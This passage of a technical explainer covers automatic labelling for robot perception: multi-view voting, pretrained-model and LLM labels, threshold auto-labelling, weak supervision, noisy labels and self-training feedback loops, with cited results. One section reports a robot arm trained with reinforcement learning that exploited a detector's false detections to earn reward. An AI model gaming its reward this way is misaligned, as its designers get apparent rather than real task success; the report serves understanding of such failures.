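Fine-tuning on these labels raised average precision from 68.23 to 80.15 in a town the robot had not visited, and from 19.67 to 27.38 in unvisited indoor scenes. True labels gave 93.76 and 41.62. The robot's own labels produced a little under half of the gain from true labels outdoors and about a third indoors, compared with four fifths in *Look Around and Learn*. The scenes and objects differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

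All three papers used Mask R-CNN, a detector from 2017. Galliena, Rosa and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* that newer image-captioning models also often give the same object conflicting descriptions from different viewpoints. They trained a model to combine many views into one description of each object, which improved standard caption scores by up to 11.86% in simulated buildings.

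### When every view is wrong

Suppose a detector names the right class on 80% of views, and the robot labels each object by a majority vote over five views. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least three views are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

or 94.2%. With 25 views it would be 99.96%.

Now suppose the detector misclassifies 15% of objects from every angle but is still right on 80% of all views. It is then right on 0.80/0.85 = 94.1% of views of the other objects. The vote labels nearly all of those other objects correctly and none of the 15%, so it labels 84.8% of all objects correctly, and adding more views cannot raise that above 85%.

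Without true labels, an operator can see how often the views agree but not how often they are right. The table adds a third, better detector and assumes only two classes.

| | Views that are right | Objects on which all five views agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 33% | 94.2% |
| 15% of objects always misread | 80% | 78% | 84.8% |
| Independent errors, better detector | 95% | 77% | 99.9% |

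Agreement between views is almost the same for the last two detectors. But with the detector that always misreads 15% of objects, about one in five unanimous labels is wrong. A worker who checked 50 unanimous labels would find about ten mistakes with that detector and almost certainly none with the better one.

This kind of error occurred in the indoor scenes of *Move to See Better*. The detector often took couches for beds with high confidence, and the method copied the mistake to other views. After fine-tuning, average precision fell from 23.54 to 18.86 for couches and from 15.18 to 5.57 for beds, even though the average over all classes rose. *Embodied Image Captioning* (Galliena, Apicella and colleagues, 2025), which also combines descriptions from many views, states that such methods assume wrong answers are not the majority.

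Ordinary driving can break that assumption even for objects the detector usually recognises well. Antonazzi, Signorelli and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robotic Semantic Segmentation*, used recordings from real rooms and a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They describe a robot that passes a cabinet and mostly sees a corner of it, which the network labels as wall. The network labels the cabinet correctly when all of it is in view, but there are too few of these correct labels to win the vote.

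Antonazzi and colleagues scored how well the labelled areas overlapped the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Combining views raised the average score over ten environments from 41.7 to 43.1, but the score fell from 34.8 to 28.8 in one environment and from 49.8 to 42.6 in another. In one set of tests, retraining on the combined labels made the network worse in five of the ten environments. The network had learned the errors that persisted across views, such as labelling doors as wall.

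One remedy is to outline each object with the help of a large pretrained model, then give the whole object its most common label. In a test on separate recordings of seven environments, the network scored 48.0 before retraining, 48.5 after retraining on the combined labels, and 52.0 after retraining on labels corrected this way.

SEAL avoids the cabinet problem because one confident view outweighs any number of doubtful ones. But it is more vulnerable to a single confident mistake, as Chaplot and colleagues acknowledge. Extra views can therefore do harm. If each view has an independent 1% chance of a wrong answer that scores higher than all the right ones, an object seen in 25 views has a 22% chance of a wrong label.

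### Wrong positions, moving objects and unknown classes

All these methods depend on matching the pixels that show the same thing in different images. An error of one degree in the robot's heading shifts a point three metres away by 5 cm, the width of a voxel. When Fang and colleagues added motion errors modelled on a real robot, the average precision of their street labels fell from 86.88 to 75.75. When a box had to overlap the true one by 30% instead of 50%, it fell only from 92.93 to 91.44. The errors therefore mostly put boxes slightly out of place. That does little harm if the robot only needs to detect a car ahead, but in the warehouse a free patch next to a pallet could get the pallet's label.

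Missing positions may be worse. In the environment where combining views reduced the overlap from 34.8 to 28.8, almost 30% of the images had no recorded position.

SEAL and *Look Around and Learn* both assume that nothing moves. If a forklift stopped in an aisle for a minute, its high scores would stay in SEAL's map after it drove off. The software could then label later photographs of the bare floor as "forklift". The warehouse operator could start a new map for every run, or combine only photographs taken within a few seconds of each other. The second option gives fewer angles, and consecutive photographs tend to share the same glare, so their errors are strongly correlated.

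*Embodied Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for rooms where people rearrange things and the light changes. It follows objects from image to image instead of fixing them in a map. The software matches boxes in consecutive images by how much they overlap and how similar their class scores are, then averages the scores over all the matched boxes. If an object is hidden and then reappears, the software can join the two sequences of boxes when the object looks similar enough. However, if the detector classifies an object differently in one view, the class scores for that view also differ, so the software is less likely to match it with the others. The method may therefore lose some of the most useful disagreements.

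Seeing an object from more angles doesn't help if the detector has no class for it. SEAL labels anything that never scores above 0.9 as "no object", so fine-tuning teaches the detector to ignore unfamiliar equipment. The same happens to a familiar object if the robot never gets a good view of it. For a robot that has to avoid obstacles, it would be safer to leave these low-scoring pixels out of the training data.

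For cushions, nightstands, shelves and beanbags, which the detector had not learned, Fang and colleagues labelled one of the 25 views of each object by hand and let the software label the rest. Training on both sets of labels gave an average precision of 70.35, slightly higher than the 68.04 from training on the hand-labelled views alone. For beanbags, the extra labels made the result worse.

### Asking someone else to settle the disagreement

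A network retrained only on labels a robot makes itself can also stop improving. Rückin, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning of Robot Vision Using Adaptive Path Planning*, simulated drone missions over real aerial photographs and retrained a network after each one. With labels from the drone's map alone, the network stopped improving after four missions. When a person also labelled a few pixels, chosen from places where the network predicted many different classes close together, it did almost as well as with full human labelling, with only about 0.5% as many pixels labelled by hand.

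*Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (Crassous, Kabouri and colleagues, July 2026) uses disagreement between the robot's views only to choose which images an outside labeller should annotate, not to make labels from the views. For each pair of successive images, the method counts the objects in the shared part of the scene that the detector found in one image but not in the other. If the detector finds an apple in both images but a pot in only one, the count is 1. This needs no depth camera or 3D map, and nobody has to decide which view was right until the labeller looks.

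The robot has a fixed budget for driving and labels. In simulation it had ten rounds, each with 400 steps and 20 labelled images, for 200 labels in all. It drove towards places where it expected high counts. After each round, the software took the 60 images with the highest counts, grouped similar ones, and sent a varied set of 20 for labelling. The detector then retrained on all the labels collected so far.

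Crassous and colleagues trained the detector on images from 64 of 90 simulated houses, then adapted it separately to each of ten others, where the simulator supplied the true labels. For the same budget, choosing images by disagreement gave a more accurate detector than choosing them at random, by number of objects or by prediction entropy. The images chosen by disagreement were also harder, with the detector's F1 score at 67 on them, compared with 78 on random images.

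The real-world test used Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot in one room with eight kinds of objects. In each of five rounds, a large pretrained model drafted labels for 20 images and a person corrected them. Choosing by disagreement again did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller than in simulation, which Crassous and colleagues attribute to the simple room and the smaller budget.

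The software picked ten routes per round from 50 that the researchers had recorded beforehand, rather than choosing Spot's path while it was driving. If the software used no route twice, it had used all 50 by the end, so the test is better evidence about choosing images than about choosing where to drive.

An outside labeller can correct a mistake that most views share, as long as at least one view differs. But if the detector makes the same mistake from every angle, or never detects the object, the views don't disagree and the labeller may never see it. At the second warehouse, disagreement would direct the worker to patches with glare and away from the cable covers. The operator should therefore spend part of the labelling budget on images chosen at random.

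## Labels from other models

When the robot Spot adapted to a new room, a large pretrained model generated draft labels. A person then corrected them because, as Crassous and colleagues note, such models make mistakes, especially on small, rare or specialised objects. An operator who needs several thousand labels may want to skip the manual correction. A vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, takes a prompt such as "pallet" and returns a box around each pallet it finds, with a confidence score. A language model takes a document and written instructions and returns a class.

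The robot could run the large model itself, but only slowly. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a small computer built for robots, the large model SAM 3 processed 2.9 images per second and a compact detector processed 188. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot would drive about half a metre between SAM 3's outputs. Training labels aren't urgent, though, and even at that speed SAM 3 could label 10,000 stored photographs in about an hour. A small model then trains on those labels, a process called distillation.

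### Common objects

*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) used three text-prompted detectors to label four public image datasets that people had already labelled, then trained a small detector on the machine labels alone. The table shows the best F1 score of the machine labels against the human labels, and the small detector's AP50 after training on each kind of label.

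| Images | F1 of machine labels | AP50, machine labels | AP50, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 20 classes | 0.79 | 71.8 | 75.6 |
| Everyday objects, 80 classes | 0.64 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| Driving, 10 classes | 0.50 | 29.8 | 43.4 |
| Many rare objects, 1,203 classes | 0.22 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

Machine labels lowered the small detector's score by about four points on everyday objects but by almost 14 on driving photographs, which look different from the images the labelling models were trained on.

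Renting a graphics processor to label all four collections cost $1.18. Griffin and colleagues estimate that an annotation service would have charged about $124,000. The $1.18 doesn't include the cost of finding good settings. To find them, they trained detectors 445 times and compared the results with human labels, which an operator in a new environment doesn't have.

The confidence threshold mattered more than any other setting, and a strict one made the trained detector worse. On the 20-class collection, raising one labelling model's threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of correct labels from 60% to 94%. But it reduced the share of objects with a label from 89% to 56%, and the small detector's AP50 fell from 71.5 to 61.2. As with the robot that pushed objects around a table, training treats every unlabelled object as background.

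### Rare and specialised classes

In the driving photographs, human labels gave an AP50 of 31 for riders and 32 for motorcycles, while machine labels gave less than 5 for both. Some settings left every rider unlabelled. Griffin and colleagues suggest that more descriptive prompts would help, since "rider" is ambiguous.

Newer systems also perform worse on unusual data. *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) presents a detector trained without human labels that reached an average precision of 57.2 on common objects but 20.8 on a collection of more unusual datasets. On a related collection, *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) found that most methods struggled to reach 10 with few or no labelled examples. The best specialist detector in *DetPO* (2026) reached 17.2 on 20 of those datasets, although general-purpose models did better with optimised prompts.

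A few human labels can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues adapted SAM 3 to six specialised datasets, using human labels for about 5% of the training images. The adapted model labelled the rest, and they trained a compact detector on both sets of labels. The table shows average precision for four of the datasets and for all six together.

| | SAM 3 unadapted | SAM 3 adapted | Compact detector, 5% human labels | Same, plus SAM 3's labels | Compact detector, all human labels |
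|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | 31.2 | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Floating waste | 18.8 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| Pigs | 2.4 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| X-rays | 0.1 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Average of six | 14.9 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 57.3 |

SAM 3's labels helped most in waste sorting, where the adapted SAM 3 was far better than a compact detector trained on the same human labels. On the X-rays, the adapted SAM 3 was worse than the compact detector, and its labels did harm. An operator can make this comparison on a few hundred human-labelled images before using the large model to label the rest.

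Yang and colleagues also avoid the threshold problem by counting uncertain detections as neither objects nor background during training. This way, the detector doesn't learn to ignore pallets when some are detected with uncertainty. In their waste-sorting test, this added only 0.15 points, compared with 16 from adapting SAM 3.

### Documents

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled a pool of almost 26,000 for $28. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better on a test set labelled by people. These classifiers had 6.5 times as many training examples, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2's individual labels were better, but it does show that they were better value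 for money.

GPT-5.2's advantage depended on its instructions. Hakimi and colleagues asked it the same two questions as the crowd workers, namely whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays them negatively. When they asked a single question instead, GPT-5.2 called 30% of comments hostile rather than 22%, and the advantage disappeared. An open-weight model flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, so its errors were concentrated in those topics.

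Language models have done worse on labels that require expertise. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, compared models with experts on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. Four models averaged 64% to 69% accuracy. All four scored at least 83% on one legal dataset and at most 47% on another. Asking them to reason step by step lowered all four averages slightly. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably do better. The gap between the two legal datasets is still a good reason to test a model on one's own classes.

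Prices vary even more than accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates that a label costs between $0.00002 and $0.28, depending on the model. At the top price, 10,000 labels would cost $2,800, over three times what Hakimi and colleagues' crowd workers would have charged. But paying more doesn't always buy better labels. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), kappa between two people was 0.87. Three large models had a kappa of 0.73 to 0.79 with people and cost at most 0.66 yuan each for the whole job. A small model that ran locally had a kappa of only 0.53, and its graphics processor cost about 51 yuan.

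### Accepting only the confident labels

Threshold-based auto-labelling uses a model's labels only where it is confident, and people label the rest. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, describe the usual procedure:

1. People label a small training set and a separate random validation set.
2. A model trains on the training set.
3. Software finds the lowest confidence threshold above which the model's error rate on the validation set, plus a safety margin, is within the tolerance.
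4. The model labels every item above the threshold, and those items leave the pool.
5. People label some of the remaining items, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats.

Even poor models can label a lot of data this way. In one artificial example, no single model of the permitted kind could do better than chance on the whole dataset, but the procedure labelled almost all of it with an error rate under 1%. This was possible because each round's model only had to be right about part of the data.

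The drawback is that the procedure needs many validation labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested it on photographs in 200 classes, with a tolerance of 10% wrong labels. They allowed up to 10,000 human labels for training, in addition to the validation labels in the table.

| Validation labels | Share of pool the model labelled | Wrong labels among these |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | none accepted |
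| 4,000 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 6,000 | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 8,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 32.2% | 9.0% |

Without the safety margin, 10,000 validation labels let the model label 44% of the pool, but 13.4% of those labels were wrong. For film reviews, which have only two classes, 200 validation labels were enough for the model to label 68% of the pool with a 2.3% error rate. Much of the difference comes from setting a separate threshold for each class, because 2,000 labels spread over 200 classes leave only ten per class.

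The same problem affects rare classes in the warehouse. If 2% of accepted labels are wrong, the chance that n of them are all correct is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about n = 150. To show that fewer than 2% of accepted "blocked" labels are wrong, the worker has to check at least 150 of them and find no mistakes. If 6% of the model's labels are "blocked", a random validation set would need about 2,500 patches to contain 150 of them. Checking only patches that the model labels "blocked" would take less work.

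A fixed threshold, such as 90% confidence, avoids the cost of validation but can leave far more errors than intended. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, tried this on three text tasks where GPT-4o's labels were wrong 19% to 38% of the time. Experts labelled everything below the threshold, but two of the finished datasets still had error rates of 7% and 10%, above the 5% target. Their own method chooses the threshold using a small random sample of expert labels. It met the target on all three tasks but saved only 14% to 28% of the expert labels, because GPT-4o's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

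Their target applies to the whole dataset, including the items labelled by experts. If a model labels 20% of the items and its errors make up 4% of the whole dataset, a fifth of its labels are wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the expected share of errors among the accepted labels. The method compares the model's uncertainty about each new item with its uncertainty about human-labelled items that it got wrong. If the model was more uncertain about nearly all of those, the new label is probably right. With a 10% limit, an image classifier that was wrong on 23% of photographs could label 73% of them. Results varied much less between runs with 500 human-labelled items than with 100, and 1,000 brought little further improvement. The guarantee requires the human-labelled items to come from the same distribution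 as the new data, so labels from the home warehouse would not meet this requirement.

### Combining hand-written rules

Where no suitable model exists, people can write labeling rules instead. One rule might mark an email as a complaint if it contains the word "refund", and another if it has several exclamation marks. Weak supervision combines many crude rules like these after estimating how accurate each one is. It can estimate accuracy without any true labels by measuring how often the rules agree.

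Suppose three rules sort emails into two classes. Each is right more often than not and equally accurate on both classes, and their mistakes are independent. If rule i is right with probability pᵢ, let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. For any two rules, let cᵢⱼ be the share of emails on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and the three pairs give

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If the first two rules agree on 74% of emails, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then c is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁ = 0.8, so the first rule is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. If the classes are equally common, each rule's vote should get the weight log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 here, so the two weaker rules narrowly outvote the strongest when they both disagree with it. Hakimi and colleagues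 used a related method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, to estimate the competence of their crowd workers.

The method fails if two rules make the same mistakes. Suppose the second and third rules are both 80% accurate but nearly identical, so they agree on 95% of emails. The first is still 90% accurate and agrees with each of them on 74%. The formula then estimates the first rule's accuracy at 75% and that of the other two at 97%, so the most accurate rule gets the lowest estimate.

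### When two models make the same mistake

An operator might have two strong models label every patch and keep only the labels on which they agree. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on a two-class task. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of patches and both wrong on 1%, so a label they agree on is right with probability 0.81/0.82 = 98.8%. If they are instead both wrong on 5% of patches, they are both right on 85%, and the probability falls to 0.85/0.90 = 94.4%. The table gives this probability for other levels of correlation between the two models' mistakes.

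| Correlation of mistakes | Both wrong | Models agree | Agreed label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 86% | 96.7% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 96% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

The more the models' mistakes overlap, the more often the models agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a label is correct. The same is true of several views of one object.

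Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of these shared errors could be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong.

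Majority voting doesn't remove errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Tseng and colleagues instead let three models read each other's reasoning and revise their labels. This improved accuracy and left fewer than ten items in dispute after two rounds, but the models sometimes agreed on a wrong label even though one of them had started with the right one.

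The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions. Earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the problem for labelling, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The operator can measure the overlap by counting the audited patches that both models get wrong. If the overlap is large, a third model that sees the same photographs is unlikely to help much. A bumper reading or a worker's visit would be more useful, because its errors have other causes.

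### A robot that pursued false detections

A detector's mistakes can do more damage when its output serves as a reward. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot arm learn by trial and error to reach for objects such as a baseball and an artificial pear. A detector marked the target in each image from a camera near the gripper. Because an object fills more of the image as the arm approaches, the reward grew with the share s of pixels that the detector marked:

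reward = 2/(1 + e^(−10s)) − 1

A marked area covering 5% of the image earns 0.24, and one covering 30% earns 0.91, whether or not it is really the target.

The arm learned the task in 60,000 steps when the detector was Detic, but never learned it with Grounding DINO, which produced many false detections. Shahriar and colleagues report that the arm tried to exploit the rewards from these false detections instead. With Grounding DINO, it completed 1,000 attempts in 100,000 steps. Each attempt lasted at most 100 steps, so almost none can have ended early by reaching the target.

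The same Grounding DINO worked well in their other experiment, where it guided a different arm to its target in 92% to 96% of trials. That arm had learned in simulation, where the marked areas were always correct. The robots and objects also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but the difference in training is a plausible explanation. A detector that is wrong on a few views does limited harm if the robot comes across them by chance, but a robot trained to increase the detector's output will learn to seek them out. The same could happen to an exploring robot like the one Chaplot and colleagues built, because its reward counts confident detections whether they are right or wrong.

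### Whether a strong model can be ground truth

The best argument for accepting a strong model's labels as ground truth is that human labels are often poor. Griffin and colleagues' models detected objects that people had missed, such as bottles attached to bicycles. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) retests its detectors against a second, independent set of annotations because the originals may be imperfect. Crowd workers agreed only moderately about the TikTok comments, and an expert who relabelled 120 of them agreed with the majority label on 88%.

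A model can also apply a rule that the robot's sensors can't detect. Driving over a cable cover would always produce the label "free", even if the second warehouse forbids crossing them. If the operator adds that rule to the prompt, the model may label the covers as blocked.

However, a model's errors tend to follow a pattern, so collecting more of its labels doesn't average them out. These errors also distort any test that relies on the labels. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. Testing a small classifier against the large model that labelled its training data has the same effect, as with the chest X-ray models and their report-reading software.

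These objections matter less for training than for measuring errors. A classifier can learn a lot from labels that are 95% right, but the operator can't use those labels to tell whether its error rate is 3% or 7%. The operator needs true labels for a random sample to measure that, and can also use them to correct the large model's labels for the rest. If the worker and the model disagree about a patch, someone can check the floor.

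## How wrong labels spread through retraining

Suppose the operator has collected 10,000 labels at the second warehouse from bumper readings, repeated views and a large pretrained model, and 500 of them are wrong. The harm these errors do depends largely on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

In *Learning from algorithm-generated pseudo-annotations for detecting ants in videos* (2023), Zhang, Imirzian and colleagues trained an ant detector on labels from a program that marked everything that moved in rainforest videos. Wind occasionally moved other things, so the program labelled the same object as an ant in some frames and as background in most. Random errors like this give similar images conflicting labels, and a network that can't fit both tends to learn the more common one, which is usually right. The program also labelled other moving insects as ants every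 time, a systematic error that no other label in the data contradicts. The detector reached an F1 score of 77% without any manual labels and 81% with manual labels for 10% of the data, the same as with manual labels for everything.

A short calculation shows why random errors can be harmless. Take all the patches that look alike, and let p be the share of them that are really blocked. If chance flips each label with probability e, the share labelled "blocked" is

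e + (1 − 2e)p

When e is below one half, this share exceeds one half exactly when p does. With enough labels, the classifier therefore gives the same answers as one trained on true labels. If chance flips only the "blocked" labels, the share is (1 − e)p. With e = 20%, most of the labels say "blocked" only when p exceeds 62.5%, so the classifier misses more obstacles. If the large model calls every cable cover free, the share for cable covers is zero.

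### How much label error models tolerate

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled digits to the training data for every correctly labelled one. Only 10.9% of the labels were then correct, but that was more than the 9.9% for each wrong class, and the network still reached 91% accuracy. It also stayed accurate when some wrong labels were more common than others, as long as the correct label was still the most common by a small margin. With more noise, the network needed more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when there were ten random labels for each and about 10,000 when there were 50.

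Operators more often have a fixed number of labels, some of which are wrong. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this with 2,818 short messages that a language model had written and labelled. They replaced some labels either at random or with the wrong answer that their network already confused most with the right one. The table shows accuracy for their network and a simple classifier based on word and letter sequences.

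| Wrong training labels | Network | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, systematic | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Systematic errors at a rate of 20% lowered the network's score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate and nearly as much as the drop from random errors at 40%. Each of the network's results with noisy labels comes from a single run, but these gaps are much larger than the differences between repeated runs on clean data.

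Random errors also lowered the network's confidence relative to its accuracy. On average, confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy with clean labels and 12.3 points below it with 20% random errors. The formula above predicts a drop, because with e = 20% the share labelled "blocked" never exceeds 80%. An operator who retrains on noisy labels should therefore choose new confidence thresholds.

Human labeling errors lower a network's accuracy more than artificial ones because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three people label each CIFAR-10 training photograph and kept a wrong label wherever anyone had given one. This made 40.2% of the labels wrong, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 77.7%. With artificial errors that confused the same classes equally often, accuracy was nine points higher. Training methods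 designed for noisy labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. One of them, which sets aside labels that are hard to fit, reached 92.6% accuracy when trained with the human errors.

Results on medical images are more mixed. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) altered the outlines of heart chambers in ultrasound images used to train a network. Random errors had surprisingly little effect, but systematic ones did more damage. The team also let the network replace suspicious outlines with its own predictions. When 12.5% of the images had outlines that were systematically too small, this raised the altered outlines' overlap with the originals from 0.52 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, but the overlap reached only 0.54 when half of the images had the error.

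But Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, found no significant difference between the effects of random and one-sided label errors on children's chest X-rays. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because they picked the images to mislabel at random within a class, which left no visible pattern in the errors for a model to learn. They also measured AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks the images, and multiplying every predicted probability by the same number doesn't change the ranking. They consider it nearly impossible to correct an error that all readers share.

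No single error rate is safe for every task. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* reports that models for tissue images could compensate for 10% wrong labels in a task with two classes and 20% in tasks with more. An average error rate can also hide errors in rare classes. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a language model's labels did badly on the same rare classes as the language model.

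### When a model trains on its own labels

Confirmation bias occurs when a model trains on its own wrong answers and so reinforces them. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and the first model learns from true labels but assigns 10% of class A to B. It is right on 95% of inputs. The second model learns from the first one's answers and turns 10% of what that model called A into B, so its accuracy is 90.5%. The third reaches 86.5%. After t rounds,

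accuracy = 50% + 50% × 0.9ᵗ

which approaches 50%, the accuracy of calling everything B.

This assumes that every model keeps all the old mistakes and adds new ones. If each model made the same mistakes on the same inputs, accuracy would stay at 95%. If the mistakes were random, later models might correct some of them.

A fixed share of true labels limits the drift. Let h be the share of each round's training labels that are true, and let aₜ be the share of class A that model t still recognises. If the true labels influence the next model in proportion to their share, then

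aₜ₊₁ = 0.9 × [h + (1 − h)aₜ]

| True labels in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 90.5% | 86.5% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 91.4% | 88.8% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose each round adds m labels from people and k from the latest model, and each model's answers differ from its training labels by at most δ in some overall measure, such as the share of inputs called A. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total drift is at most

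(m + k)/m × δ

In the example, δ is five percentage points, so with 20% true labels the share called A can fall by at most 25 points. It falls by 17.9 points.

The limit is useful only if δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto tested a model that labels people in photographs of activities such as cooking. About 70% of the labels in the photographs they tracked were "female", but the first model applied that label to 90%. With δ at 20 points and one in five new labels coming from people, the limit allows a drift of 100 points, so it rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the model labeled 97% of the photographs "female", and it still labeled 95% that way when people supplied half of the new labels. In another test, half of the photographs showed dogs, and the first model labeled close to half as dogs. After 90 rounds with one in five new labels coming from people, that share had risen by only 0.8 points,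 and accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown.

The difference comes from how a model labels ambiguous inputs. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that could show either a nurse or a doctor, where two thirds of the labels are "nurse". If a model always picks the likelier label, it labels all of these photographs "nurse", and the next dataset has a larger share of "nurse" labels. Picking "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share constant, but only 56% of the individual labels are right, instead of 67%.

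Because a classifier picks the likelier answer, a modest share of correct labels can also fail to change its output. If the worker correctly labels 20% of the cable covers as blocked and the classifier labels the other 80% as free, the next classifier will probably call them all free. To prevent this, the operator would have to give each of the worker's labels more than four times the weight of each of the classifier's, or leave out the classifier's labels for cable covers. Both remedies require recording where every label came from. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked their system's translations because they feared training on its output.

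Self-training can also improve a model at first. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a linear model that repeatedly retrains on its own predictions. When there are twice as many features as examples, and the one feature that matters varies 25 times as much as the others, the error inherited from noisy first labels halves with every round. But the model also gradually loses the real signal. As a percentage of the error of a model that has learned nothing, the error from this loss grows from 0.15% at the start to 4.4% after five rounds and 12% after ten. Total error can therefore fall and then rise, and the best number of rounds depends on how noisy the first labels were.

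Research on model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on their own output, points to similar precautions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends capping the share of model-made data, keeping real data in every round, and holding one human-trained model fixed. In the two-class example, if the first model supplied the labels in every round, accuracy would stop falling at 90.5%. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard assumptions a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But they also construct cases outside those assumptions in which a model collapses quickly even with the original data still in the training set.

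### When decisions shape the data

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions determine which data it sees next. For example, a robot gets no labels for the patches of ground it avoids, and repeated retraining can widen this blind spot.

Predictive policing software, a well-studied example, uses records of past crime to decide where police patrol, and the crime they find there enters the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two areas each day, choosing each with a probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area's records grow slightly faster, which brings more visits and still more records, until it gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a split that depends on the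 initial records and early luck.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, starting from 609 recorded incidents in the first and 379 in the second. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. The simulation used real records, but it doesn't show what police in Oakland did. Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and patrol findings count equally, their formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is still slightly too many.

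Their remedy is to discard some of the findings. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the simulations, the split of patrols then moved to about the right level. This has the same effect as dividing each audited label by its chance of selection, and neither correction helps with an area that nobody visits. Discarding findings also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in both areas.

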